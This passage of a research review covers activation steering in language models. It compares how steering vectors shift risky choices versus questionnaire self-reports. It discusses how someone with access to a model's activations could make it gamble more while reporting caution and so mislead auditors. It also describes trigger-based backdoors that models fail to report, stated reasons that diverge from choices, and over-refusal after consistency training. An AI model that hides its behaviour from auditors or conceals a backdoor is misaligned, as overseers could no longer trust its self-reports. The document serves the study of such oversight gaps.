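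The quantity cue is not entirely a shortcut, because turning many cards is exactly what a risk-taker does in the card game. As Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge, the edit may therefore remove part of the intended behaviour along with the wording. The result shows that task instructions change choices mostly by pushing the model towards larger quantities. It gives no evidence of a broader preference for risk that would affect choices without that push.

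### Do own-choice directions just mean "pick a large number"?

The own-choice directions come from games ranked by the size of the model's answer, so they could just represent a high answer. Two results count against the simplest version of this explanation.

The own-choice directions keep 74% of their effect after vector editing removes all twelve cues, including the instructions to choose many cards, many pumps or a large number. Their cosines with the seven cues about wording and quantity are no higher than those of random vectors. The weak transfer between games described in the previous section counts against a general preference for large numbers.

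The argument needs both results. The weak transfer could mean that the card vector stands for "many cards" and the balloon vector for "many pumps", but cue removal makes this less likely because the removed cues included instructions for each of those quantities. The 74% that survived cue removal could reflect a general preference for high answers that the researchers' texts failed to capture, but the weak transfer counts against that.

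The direction may still encode the number the model is about to give at the answer position, in a form specific to that game, and instructions about quantity may not reproduce that form. The direction could also encode how favourable the odds are, as the previous section explained. Researchers could test the first possibility by asking the model how many cards it would leave face down, so that a lower number means more risk. A vector for risk-taking should then lower the answer, while a vector for high answers should raise it.

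Kocielnik and colleagues argue that any cue they missed would inflate the remaining effects, so the true separation between channels should be at least as strong as they report. This argument holds for task instructions, where a more complete list of cues could only reduce the 32% further. But for the own-choice family, a missing cue might account for some of the 74%, in which case the gap would be between self-report and a habit specific to one game.

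### Shared components among the self-report directions

Own-choice and task-instruction vectors change choices mostly through different directions. When the researchers removed each family's directions from the other's vectors, both families kept about 92% of their effect. Steering can apparently push a model towards more cards or pumps in several separate ways.

The self-report vectors overlap much more. Risk dispositions keep 72% of their effect, on average, when vector editing removes one other self-report family, and Big Five profiles keep 76%. When it removes all the other self-report families at once, risk dispositions keep only 7% (interval −11% to 25%) and Big Five profiles keep 33% (24% to 42%).

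Joint removal reduces a vector's effect more than single removals do because different families share different components with it. Suppose half of a vector's effect comes from a component it shares with task instructions and half from a component it shares with Big Five profiles. Removing both families leaves no effect, although removing either one leaves 50% and makes the vector look partly independent. Task instructions lose less than the dispositional families. They keep 93% of their effect on self-reports after single removals and 51% after joint removal, so part of that effect comes from components that the descriptions of people don't contain.

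This overlap might reflect a shared representation of the model as bold, or a shared tendency to agree with questionnaire statements. Removing the twelve cues leaves 64% to 66% of the effect in all three self-report families, so agreement and the other cues explain only about a third of it. The cue for agreeing with DOSPERT items is also almost orthogonal to the Risk-Domains vector, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.036 in any model, while the cosine between the Risk-Domains and Thrill-Seeking vectors is 0.58 to 0.77.

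Shared wording is hardest to rule out as an explanation for OCEAN-Profile's results. The recipe's closest phrase is about as similar in meaning to a Big Five item as the closest phrase in the cue built from those items. Its success on the Big Five questionnaire is therefore weaker evidence that the model's self-description changed.

### Removing directions from the model's activations

Steering lost much more of its effect when the researchers removed directions from the activations. They removed the other families that move the same channel, one at a time, and the table below shows the averaged results.

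| Family and output | Vector editing | Activation editing |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions, choices | 92% | 61% (34 to 87) |
| Own choices, choices | 92% | 40% (24 to 56) |
| Risk dispositions, self-report | 72% | 38% (35 to 41) |
| Big Five profiles, self-report | 76% | 32% (30 to 34) |

Vectors that start out nearly independent can therefore rely on some of the same directions in later layers. On the Big Five Inventory, removing random directions usually caused almost no loss, so most of the loss there depends on which directions are removed. On DOSPERT, the median loss was barely greater than with random directions, so the evidence for shared later processing is weaker there.

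When the researchers removed the twelve cues from the activations, steering had no effect on self-reports in any family. Median retention was −11%, compared with 99% after removing twelve random directions. But removing the cues also changed the models' questionnaire answers when the researchers added no steering vector, so the result doesn't establish that self-reports depend only on surface cues. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that the removal may disrupt the process of answering rather than remove information about risk.

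The design of the cues makes that explanation plausible. Four of the twelve cues contrast a rating of 5 with a rating of 1, so removing them may leave the model unable to move its answer along the scale, even if it still represents itself as bolder.

A similar explanation may apply to the dispositional families' dependence on task instructions. Removing the task-instruction directions from the activations reduced the dispositional families' effect on self-reports by 58% to 77%. But the researchers traced the changes that dispositional vectors cause from layer to layer and found that they overlapped with the task-instruction directions only about as much as expected by chance. The models also still answered the Big Five Inventory fairly normally without those directions. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the removed directions help convert a steering signal into a numerical rating, whatever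 the signal is about.

When the researchers removed own-choice directions from the activations, task instructions kept only 29% (20% to 38%) of their effect on self-reports, although the same directions had made no difference in vector editing. The researchers do not interpret this result. It might come from general machinery for answering, but a real connection between choices and self-reports in the later layers is also possible.

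### Which account of the gap survives

The first section described three possible explanations: separate representations, a shared representation with different outputs, and an artefact of how researchers ask. The first fits these results best, provided the claim is limited to the directions that these nine recipes found. Choices and self-reports each respond to their own directions, and those directions keep their effects when vector editing removes the other's directions. The apparent exception, task instructions, loses most of its effect on choices without the cues.

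If one representation governed both choices and self-reports, a vector that changed it should change both, at least somewhat. Neither the own-choice vectors nor the dispositional vectors do this reliably. A weaker version of the shared-representation account is still possible, because activation editing suggests that effects can converge in later layers, and some own-choice vectors change self-reports in individual models.

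The gap between choices and self-reports could still be an artefact, because the recipes use activations from different positions and the own-choice directions hardly transfer from one game to the other. But an artefact is less likely given that the gap remains when researchers add the same vector to both kinds of test. Kocielnik and colleagues call the gap "representational", which fairly describes the directions they tested, but they haven't found separate representations of "real" and "reported" risk-taking. A different method may find vectors that their recipes missed, including some that change both outputs.

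### Combining two directions

If choices and self-reports respond to separate directions, adding a direction for each should shift both. Reversing only the self-report direction should then shift self-reports the other way, while choices shift as before. If both respond to a single shared direction, reversing one of the two added components would weaken or reverse their combined effect, so choices and self-reports would still move together.

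To test this, the researchers scaled own-choice and dispositional directions to the same length, then mixed them. The two components pushed risk-taking the same way in the aligned version and opposite ways in the opposed version. The table shows how often the outputs moved together or in opposite ways, as intended.

| Model | Aligned: outputs moved together | Opposed: outputs moved apart |
|---|---|---|
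| Qwen | 89% | 89% |
| OLMo | 75% | 69% |
| Llama | 93% | 83% |
| Ministral | 99% | 70% |
| All models | 91% | 77% |

Without steering, choices and self-reports disagreed in 19 of 48 cases, which is consistent with chance. The aligned combinations therefore created agreement that was not reliably there before. In every model, reversing one component greatly increased disagreement, which a single shared direction can't explain.

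These percentages count only the direction of each change, so a small rise in the log-odds of turning many cards counts the same as a large one. Two unrelated changes would go in the same direction about half the time. When the outputs moved in opposite directions, the model may have described itself as only slightly more cautious than before while its most likely choice stayed the same, so these cases don't necessarily show a model that calls itself cautious and then gambles.

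The researchers left out cases where the self-report component did not push its questionnaire towards more risk when used alone. This excluded DOSPERT for Qwen and OLMo, so the figures for those two models cover only the Big Five risk score. Most of the effect remains with every case included: the aligned combinations moved the outputs together 87% of the time, and the opposed ones moved them apart 70.5% of the time.

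The mixtures that most reliably moved card choices and self-reports apart had the weakest effect on choices. As the self-report component's share of the mixture increased, the two moved apart more often, rising from 66% to 87% of cases, but the effect on card choices fell from 42.4 to 8.8 control SDs.

### Why some models resist

Spillover is the change in self-reports that an own-choice vector causes by itself. Suppose such a vector raises choices by 40 units and self-reports by 3, while a dispositional vector raises self-reports by 8 and leaves choices unchanged. If the effects add, steering with both vectors raises choices by 40 and self-reports by 11. With the dispositional vector reversed, choices still rise by 40, but self-reports change by 3 − 8 = −5, so the two move in opposite directions. If the spillover were 10 instead of 3, self-reports would change by 10 − 8 = 2 and would still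 rise along with choices.

The measurements fit this explanation. The opposed combinations succeeded about 3.8 percentage points less often for each additional control SD of spillover. The card-based Choice-Contrast vector in Ministral, one of the exceptions from the previous section, has the largest spillover on both questionnaires. Opposed combinations that included it separated the outputs in only about 40% of cases. There are few examples of spillover this large, so the trend is more reliable at moderate levels.

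Steering a model toward one concept will probably affect others to some extent. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts can't all have directions at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so steering one of them must affect others. The same problem arises in a language model if it represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

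Overlap with the extracted self-report directions is probably not the main cause of the spillover. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed that overlap from the own-choice vectors, the vectors lost under 1% of their length and kept about 80% of their effect on self-reports. The combinations separated the outputs almost as often as before, with differences of at most 1.9 percentage points. The spillover may come from self-report directions that the nine recipes did not find, or from later layers that connect the two outputs. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

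### What this means for audits

An auditor cannot safely use a questionnaire to decide whether a model needs longer behavioural tests if someone else can change the model's activations. That person could make the model choose more risk while reporting less, so the auditor would be reassured as the behaviour got worse. When choices and self-reports moved in opposite directions, the model chose more risk while reporting less in 47% to 50% of cases, so this more dangerous kind of disagreement was about as common as the reverse.

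The threat requires access to a model's internals. The company running a hosted model has that access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, but an ordinary user of a hosted model does not. The experiments don't show whether a model would enter this state during normal training or use, or how often an audit of a deployed agent would go wrong.

Checking once that a model's self-reports match its choices is also not enough. The aligned combinations produced such a match by adding two separate directions, so a match doesn't prove that one disposition controls both. If a later change to the model affects only its choices, the earlier check won't reveal the change. Auditors should repeat the behavioural tests after any change to the model and use questionnaires as a supplement.

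Self-reports can also shift without any change to the intervention. In Konrad's *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, three open models answered questions about emotion-like states under a fixed intervention on their activations. Example answers from the wrong source shifted the models' reports towards those examples, although the effect was smaller when the prompt explicitly tied the report to the intervention. Konrad recommends testing whether a report stays the same when the prompt changes in these ways before treating it as evidence about the model itself. The same test is a sensible minimum for risk questionnaires, but a model could pass it and still choose differently from what it reports.

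Kocielnik and colleagues propose two checks that auditors can run with few resources if they can inspect a model's activations. The first measures whether the directions that change self-reports overlap with those that change choices. The second removes surface cues from a steering vector and tests whether the vector still has its effect. Either check could reveal that an apparent link between self-report and behaviour is weak, but neither could establish that the link is strong, because orthogonal vectors can share later processing and a list of surface cues is never complete.

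## Trained vectors that change choices and self-description together

None of the nine recipes in the previous two sections reliably changed both choices and self-reports once the researchers removed surface cues. Fine-tuning can change both. In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues trained some language models to always choose the risky option in two-option questions, and others to always choose the safe one. The training questions didn't label the risky option, and none were about the models themselves. Afterwards, the models trained on risky answers described themselves as risk-seeking, and those trained on safe answers described themselves as cautious.

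In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside Google's Gemma 3 12B and found that this fine-tuning mostly adds one vector to the model's activations. They also trained such a vector directly, without fine-tuning the model, and it changed both the model's choices and its self-description.

### How low-rank fine-tuning works

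Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. If part of a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the corrected output is

y = Wx + s·B(Ax)

Matrix A turns x into a short list of r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank. Matrix B turns that list into a full-length output, and s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while a rank-64 adapter holds 512,000 and a rank-1 adapter holds 8,000.

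At rank 1, B is a single column, so the correction always points along that column and only its size and sign depend on the input. If the size and sign barely vary, the adapter acts like a steering vector. Wang and colleagues used rank 64, which allows corrections in many directions, so the method did not force their adapters to act this way.

### From fine-tuning to a single vector

The training data consisted of 288 questions. One offered a choice between a meme certain to get 100 likes and a meme that would get either 1,000 likes or none. The researchers randomised whether A or B was the risky option, so a model could not get the right answers by favouring one letter. They held back a fifth of the questions to test the trained models. A model with an adapter on all layers chose the trained option on about 97% of these questions, and models with an adapter on only one layer, from about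 layer 18 to layer 28, did equally well.

To measure self-description, the researchers asked the model ten questions, such as how it would rate its own risk predisposition from 1 to 10, and compared its scores for the risky and safe answers. They left out the chat template because, with it, the model tends to reply that it is a language model without a personality. The adapters moved the answers towards the trained behaviour, and one adapter at layer 22 did about as well as adapters on every layer.

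Wang and colleagues then measured what the layer-22 adapter was adding. They ran the model on a passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of an enemy fleet and on one of the training questions about risk. For each of the last 20 tokens of each text, they subtracted the layer's output without the adapter from its output with it. The absolute cosine was close to 1 for almost all 780 pairs of the resulting 40 vectors, so the adapter was pushing along nearly the same line in both texts.

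To extract a steering vector, the researchers scaled the difference vectors to length 1, averaged them, and scaled the result to match the typical size of the adapter's effect. For the model trained on safe choices, the output words that the vector made more likely included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The words it made least likely included "thrilling" and "exhilarating".

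The researchers also trained a vector from scratch, starting with a random vector of length 1. They added it at layer 22 on the last token before the answer and adjusted it until the model chose the trained option. The resulting vector scored higher on new choices than the layer-22 adapter did, and it changed self-descriptions at least as well.

The trained vector for safe choices had a cosine of 0.5 with the extracted one. That is far above the average of about 0.01 for random vectors in a model this size, but projecting either vector onto the other keeps only half its length. Wang and colleagues found even lower similarity in another task, where training from different random starting points produced quite different vectors that all worked. A trained vector is therefore one of many that can produce the behaviour, and the cosine doesn't show whether the shared part is what changes the self-descriptions.

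The vector trained from scratch leaves every weight in Gemma unchanged, so the later layers of the ordinary model must already turn this vector into riskier (or safer) choices and matching self-descriptions. This suggests a simpler reading of the fine-tuning result than that of Kocielnik and colleagues, who take it as a sign that training can strengthen a link between choices and self-reports that is weak in the original model.

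### Whether self-description needs its own machinery

If the model computed its self-descriptions and its choices in different places, a vector might affect them most strongly at different layers. To check this, the researchers added the extracted vector at each of Gemma's 48 layers in turn, at doses from ±0.001 to ±2.048. They used 40 questions in four sets, which included choices in the training format, questions unlike those in training, self-descriptions, and questions reworded to leave out "you". The vector affected all four sets at roughly the same layers. The effect on self-descriptions may have appeared at slightly later layers, but so did the effect on other questions that weren't in the training format.

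The researchers took this as evidence against separate machinery for self-description. A reader objected that self-description could still need a further step, and one of the researchers agreed that the evidence wasn't conclusive. The self-description questions closely resembled the training task, so a better test would use a behaviour where the two are less alike.

Removing "you" made little difference to the answers. This fits the idea that the model uses the same mechanism to make choices and to describe itself, but the vector may simply make it favour the risky answer to any question about risk, even one that isn't about the model.

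*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It tested whether models can predict their own behaviour and concluded that they rely on a general theory of how AI systems behave, with little knowledge specific to themselves. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models' self-reports were 0.15 lower than their reports about a generic agent. Asking a steered model the same question about another agent would show whether the vector specifically changes how the model describes itself.

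### A learned rule that the model could not report

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe option otherwise. LoRA and a single trained vector both reached close to 100% accuracy on new examples. The vector's result is surprising because the researchers added the vector whether or not the trigger was present.

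The explanation is probably attention, the mechanism by which one token collects information from earlier ones. At the final token, the model computes a query, a vector that determines which earlier tokens to collect information from. The added vector may change this query so that the final token collects information from the trigger if there is one. When the researchers restored the unsteered model's queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working.

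The models couldn't report this rule. The researchers asked about backdoors in ten ways, with the answers in both orders. The original model and a control model, whose training data contained triggers unrelated to risk, both claimed to have a backdoor more often than the models that really had one. Betley and colleagues, using a slightly different design in which the model behaved normally without the trigger, had found some ability to report backdoors. When Wang and colleagues tried that design, the control model claimed a backdoor less often, but the original model still claimed one as often as the backdoored models. The backdoor also worked much less well in this version.

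One suggested reason for the first failure is that training a model to act safely also teaches it to deny having a backdoor, since a safe model wouldn't have one. Even when the researchers trained the vector directly, a vector that changed the model's choices as intended did not guarantee an accurate self-report. Gemma could report a tendency that applied to every question, but not one that depended on a trigger.

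### Insecure code and a word game

In November 2025, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to two other behaviours in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained one model to write insecure code and another to play a game where it tries to make the user say a secret word without saying the word itself. For risky choices, they used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which Zhu and colleagues had steered with vectors built from its preferences.

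They extracted one vector from each rank-1 adapter by finding the main direction of the changes it made. They trained another, v, by minimising

L(v) = −log P(desired answer | prompt, v)

The loss falls as the desired answer becomes more likely, and it includes no term for self-description. The table shows the share of self-report answers that matched the trained behaviour. "Ring" and "spring" are the secret words.

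| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game, "ring" | Game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Extracted vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A single vector changed self-reports about as much as the rank-1 adapter did. But the study gives no matching figures for the code that the steered models wrote or how well they played the game, so it doesn't show that a single vector also changes either behaviour.

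Some of the questions also revealed a lot about what they were testing. One told the model that researchers had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asked which way. Another simply asked whether it preferred risk or safety. Every method scored 1.00 on risk, so the test can't show which works best.

Bozoukov and colleagues made a comparison that Wang and colleagues did not. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on both risky choices and insecure code, then tested each behaviour's vectors on questions about the other. The risk vectors produced matching answers about code only 18% to 22% of the time, and the code vectors produced matching answers about risk 10% or 11% of the time. It is therefore unlikely that just any strong vector would produce the high scores.

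The cosine similarities between the two sets of vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. The researchers call these values near zero, although the largest are well above chance for such a model. Removing the overlap made little difference. The risk vectors still scored at least 0.92 on risk, and the code vectors scored 0.82 to 0.87 on code. The vectors don't seem to encode a general ability to describe oneself, which would have helped with both behaviours.

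### When the vector from fine-tuning does not produce a report

The July 2026 study by Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found a less consistent effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to have behaviours that usually stay hidden, then measured the trace that training left on ordinary prompts:

trace = (mean activation of the fine-tuned model) − (mean activation of the original model)

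They added each trace to its own fine-tuned model at all 40 layers and asked 12 questions about unusual behaviour. The prompts supplied the start of an answer, such as "Yes. Sometimes I respond in", to encourage disclosure. The table shows the change in the share of questions where at least one answer named the behaviour.

| Training data | Broader behaviour the model acquired | Change in self-report |
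|---|---|---|
| Numbers paired with former German cities | Bringing up German nationalism and Nazi-era history | +0.25 |
| Recipes with poison added to fish dishes | Giving dangerous advice | −0.58 |
| False answers to trivia questions | Giving false answers in general | −0.08 |

With only 12 questions, these changes amount to three more successes, seven fewer and one fewer. The last two traces may have failed because they contained too little of the trained behaviour to produce a self-report. Those two models mostly didn't show the behaviour in response to ordinary prompts, and none of the 100 output words that each trace most promoted near the end of the model concerned poison or lies. In the first case, 12 of the 100 words concerned Germany. The test shows that not every vector left by fine-tuning produces a self-report, but it doesn't show what a vector that strongly carried those behaviours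 would do.

Another of Kutsyk and Zieliński's experiments matches the own-choice results more closely, because an averaged vector changed what the model did much more than what it said about itself. They trained a model to reply in French after a hidden trigger, then built a vector from the difference between its average activations on the training data and on ordinary prompts. At one strong dose of the vector, 99.8% of the model's answers to questions about its behaviour were in French, and none described the habit in English. One answer denied, in French, that the model had any unusual characteristics. The best dose and layer they found produced a clear report on only 8% of prompts.

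### Why own-choice directions give a different result

Wang and colleagues found vectors that change both choices and self-reports, while Kocielnik and colleagues found that own-choice directions strongly changed choices but usually not self-reports. Both findings can be true, but the own-choice directions also came from risky decisions, so the difference needs an explanation. The studies differ in several ways.

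| Design choice | Trained vectors for risk | Own-choice directions |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Many invented scenarios | Versions of one game |
| Method | Adjust a vector or adapter until the answers change | Compare activations on boards with high and low answers |
| Self-report | Direct questions about attitude to risk | DOSPERT and the Big Five Inventory |
| Main comparison | Unmodified and fine-tuned models | Eight random vectors |
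| Models | Gemma, 9 and 12 billion weights; Qwen, 32 billion | Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral, 7 or 8 billion weights |

Nobody has varied these one at a time, so every explanation below is an inference from the designs.

The variety of scenarios seems the most likely cause. A vector that means "turn more cards" will change answers in the card game but won't help the model choose between two memes. To work across hundreds of invented situations, a vector has to use something they share, which is mainly risk. The own-choice directions never had to work across such varied situations, and they barely transferred from cards to balloons.

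The two-number model from the first section shows how this could work. The log-odds of taking the gamble are 0.4 times the first number plus 0.2 times the second. Training on that choice alone first pushes the vector along (2, 1), which leaves the self-report unchanged. If training also includes a second kind of choice, with log-odds of 0.4 times the first number minus 0.2 times the second, and weights the two equally, their effects on the second number cancel and the vector is pushed along (1, 0). That vector makes both choices riskier and raises the probability that the model calls itself a risk-taker, even though the training included no self-reports.

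Optimisation may help because it adjusts a vector according to its effect on the output, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The own-choice directions had large effects on choices without any optimisation, so the averaging method didn't simply produce weak vectors. Optimising a vector on the card game might only make it better at getting the model to turn more cards.

The format of the self-report questions is a more serious alternative explanation. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is close to the training task, so a vector that promotes cautious words could change the answer directly. The questions in DOSPERT and the Big Five Inventory are less explicit about risk. Bozoukov and colleagues also asked for a risk rating from 0 to 100, so promoting words like "cautious" is unlikely to explain all of their results. But no one has reported how these trained vectors affect answers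 to DOSPERT, and they might do no better there than the own-choice directions.

Differences in controls matter less for the main conflict. A random vector would be unlikely to make the model choose the trained option nearly every time when the letters are shuffled, and vectors for insecure code did poorly on the questions about risk. Random vectors would still help judge small changes in self-description, especially with only ten questions.

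Dose is also a weak explanation. When Kocielnik and colleagues raised the dose eightfold, the own-choice directions' average effect on self-reports stayed just inside the range they expected from random vectors. But the two studies' doses aren't directly comparable, because Gemma rescales a layer's output after the point where Wang and colleagues add their vector.

The model used could matter more. One own-choice vector changed both choices and self-description in Ministral, and Kocielnik and colleagues did not test any Gemma model.

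### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could build four kinds of vector in the same model by using either averaging or training, with data from either the card game or varied scenarios. They would add each vector at the same layer and token, and set its strength so that it raised the log-odds of a risky choice by the same amount as the others on new examples from its own source. Otherwise, a vector could appear to affect self-reports more simply because it was stronger.

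They would then measure choices in both sources, answers to direct questions about risk, and the two questionnaires. They should also reverse the DOSPERT scale and ask the direct questions about another agent. The best control would be vectors trained on the same scenarios with the "risky" and "safe" labels shuffled. These would go through the same optimisation without encoding anything consistent about risk.

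| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Varied scenarios | Both vectors from varied scenarios change self-reports, and neither card vector does |
| Optimisation | Both trained vectors change self-reports, and neither averaged vector does |
| Question format | Vectors change answers to direct questions but not the questionnaires |
| Weak controls | Vectors with shuffled labels change self-reports just as much |
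| Choice of model | The same vectors change both outputs in Gemma but not in Llama |

More than one explanation could be right. For example, if only the vector trained on varied scenarios changed self-reports, both the variety and the optimisation would matter.

### Training a model to be consistent

Self-consistency training directly rewards a model when its self-description matches its behaviour. *Position* (2026) proposes such an objective for personality questionnaires, with a score for whether the traits a model declares match what it does in a task. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tested the general idea on coin flips and on refusals of harmful requests.

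In each training step, the model describes how it handles some type of input and, in a separate context, responds to an actual input of that type. A score φ is high when the description predicts the response, and training minimises

L = −E[φ(description, response)]

E[·] is the average over the model's sampled descriptions and responses. The researchers can update only the descriptions, only the responses, or both.

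In the coin task, a model learned to produce flips from 100 named coins with different biases. Its reward for reporting a coin's bias was the log-probability of its own flips under the bias it reported. If the model produces seven heads and three tails, reporting a bias of 0.7 gives a reward of 7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 ≈ −6.1, while reporting 0.5 gives 10 ln 0.5 ≈ −6.9, so the accurate report gets the higher reward.

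Pres and colleagues held ten coins out of the consistency training. On these coins, the match between the reported bias and the flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on the true biases of the other coins did only slightly better. The consistency training never rewarded the model for describing the held-out coins, so the model probably drew on information that it also used to produce the flips.

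For refusals, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to state rules for eight types of request and held out two more types for testing. Gemini then wrote requests that Llama would refuse if it followed the rules. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after the researchers trained only its descriptions. Training only the responses reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

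A model can easily appear consistent by following vague rules. Without safeguards, models often settled on "be safe" as a rule for every situation, which is hard to contradict and useless for prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* also reports that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour can improve its predictions of that behaviour but also changes the behaviour.

Pres and colleagues measured only outputs, so their results don't show that training links choices and self-reports inside the model. A model could learn an accurate description of its usual behaviour and store it separately from whatever produces that behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues similarly warn in their questionnaire study that agreement between self-report and behaviour may come from a common origin in training, without either influencing the other.

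Kutsyk and Zieliński come closer to building an internal link. They trained an adapter that keeps a behaviour's direction active while the model describes itself. For the French habit, the adapter produced clear English reports in 16.6% of answers at a fixed point in training. The figure was 4.8% without the part of the training that aligns activations with the behaviour's direction, and zero when a random direction replaced the behaviour's direction. But the adapter is an auditing tool attached to a finished model, and the researchers did not test whether its reports would change if the behaviour later changed.

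Steering could provide that test. After consistency training on risky choices, researchers could add an own-choice vector that makes the model gamble more, then ask the model about its attitude to risk. Its self-report should change along with its choices if the training had linked the two, but would stay the same if the model had only memorised a description of its usual behaviour.

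## What steered models say about their reasons and goals

People who check an AI agent's records mostly read free text, in which the model can explain why it took a gamble or what it is trying to achieve. Nobody seems to have steered a model's risk-taking and then compared its choices with the reasons it gives for them. Kocielnik and colleagues collected questionnaire ratings, and Zhu and colleagues steered completions that described risky events without explaining a choice. The best evidence on stated reasons concerns two other traits, altruism and forgiveness.

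### Altruism in six games

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B while it played games about sharing and cooperation. To build the altruism vector, they had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas under five altruistic instructions and five self-interested ones. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs where the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50. The vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of answers, and they added it at layer 20 of 28.

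| Game | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of $100 to give to another player, who has no say |
| Ultimatum | How much of $100 to offer a player who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing |
| Trust | How much of $100 to send to a player, who receives triple the sum and decides how much to return |
| Overfishing | How many fish to take from a shared lake, which collapses if the two players take more than 100 |
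| Prisoner's Dilemma | Whether to cooperate or defect |
| Apology | How much to pay a player who lost $100 because of the model |

The model gave its decision and a brief justification in the same reply. In the Dictator Game, its average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a dose of 3. Positive doses also raised its payments in the Ultimatum and Apology games.

Steering also changed the justifications. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per reply at a dose of −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at +3. In the Apology Game, "payoff" fell from 2.5 times per reply at −3 to 1.5 without steering and 0.06 at +3. The word "kind" almost never appeared without steering but appeared 1.1 times per reply at +3.

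Negative doses were less effective at changing the model's choices. The model became slightly more self-interested down to a dose of −2, but at stronger negative doses its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose. At −3 in the Dictator Game, it wrote about utility seven times as often as usual, even though its choices were moving back towards generosity. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. Another possibility is that strong steering damaged the model, since at extreme doses its stated reasoning sometimes didn't match its final choice and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Sun and Zhang did not compare the vector with random ones, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

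### Forgiving words and smaller sums

The replies and choices diverged most clearly with a forgiveness vector, which Sun and Zhang built in the same way and tested in eight situations. GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies as more forgiving at positive doses in every game, but in several games the choices became less forgiving as the dose rose.

In one situation, the model played the Trust Game with someone who had previously returned nothing. Under strong steering, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent smaller amounts, around $30, whereas a forgiving player might send a large sum again. Without steering, it more often sympathised with the other player's difficulties and mentioned what it could gain by investing. In another game, the model could pay $5 to make a player who had taken too much lose $15. Its choices there also became less forgiving while its ratings rose.

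Sometimes what a model said and what it chose changed in the same direction but by very different amounts. In the Apology Game, raising the dose of the altruism vector from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the payment by only half.

These results are a good reason not to judge a steered model's behaviour by its tone, but they are weaker evidence that its stated reasons are false. "Send a little to rebuild trust" is a good explanation for sending $30, even though the reply's tone and the payment differ in how forgiving they are. The rating is also an imperfect measure of the justification, because GPT-4.1-mini read the whole reply, including the decision. The same model had selected the answers used to build the vector, which Sun and Zhang acknowledge could make the results circular.

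The Trust Game is also a gamble, since the other player may keep everything. A smaller payment could therefore reflect more caution as well as less forgiveness, and the steered replies did stress avoiding unnecessary risk. The forgiveness vector may have made the model more cautious in both its words and its choices, but the study didn't measure risk-taking separately.

### Expectations of other players

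Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects from others, using instructions to assume that people are generous or selfish, or that they forgive or hold grudges. The researchers then rewrote the games so that the model had to predict the other player's behaviour, such as how much that player would give it.

The expectation vectors changed these predictions more, and more often in the intended direction, than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness did. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of vector are partly distinct. If so, an experimenter could make a model more generous without making it expect much more generosity from others.

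The comparison tests both kinds of vector on predictions but doesn't report whether the expectation vectors change the model's own giving. A vector built from text about other people also has an obvious advantage on questions about other people. For risk, the matching test is to ask the steered model about another agent as well as about itself, as the previous section suggested for trained vectors.

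### A reason may follow from the choice

A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so once a reply contains "I will give $55", almost any sensible continuation will mention kindness or fairness. The vector may have changed only the number, which the model then explained as it would have without steering. If so, the changed justification results from the changed choice and provides no additional evidence about the model's motives.

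If the model writes its reasoning first, the vector may instead change the reasoning, which then leads to a different choice. Or the vector may directly change both the reasoning and the choice. The games study can't distinguish these cases because the model gave its choice and justification together.

One test is to write the model's choice for it, then let it continue with a reason while the vector is on or off. The table shows invented results for the choice between a sure $5 and a 5% chance of $100.

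| Choice written for the model | Vector for risk-taking | Reasons that mention excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $5 | Off | 5% |
| Sure $5 | On | 8% |
| Gamble | Off | 60% |
| Gamble | On | 64% |

Changing the choice raises the share by 55 or 56 percentage points, while adding the vector raises it by only 3 or 4. In this example, the reasons are almost entirely a by-product of the choice. If the vector had raised the share from 5% to 40% when the sure $5 was already written as the choice, it would have been affecting the reasons directly.

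Researchers could also use a separate session, with the vector on and no gamble in the conversation, to ask the model what matters most to it when it chooses between a certain and an uncertain reward. A changed answer couldn't result from explaining an earlier choice, because there wouldn't be one. The answer could still change because the vector simply makes bold words more likely, so random vectors and vectors built from word lists would be useful controls.

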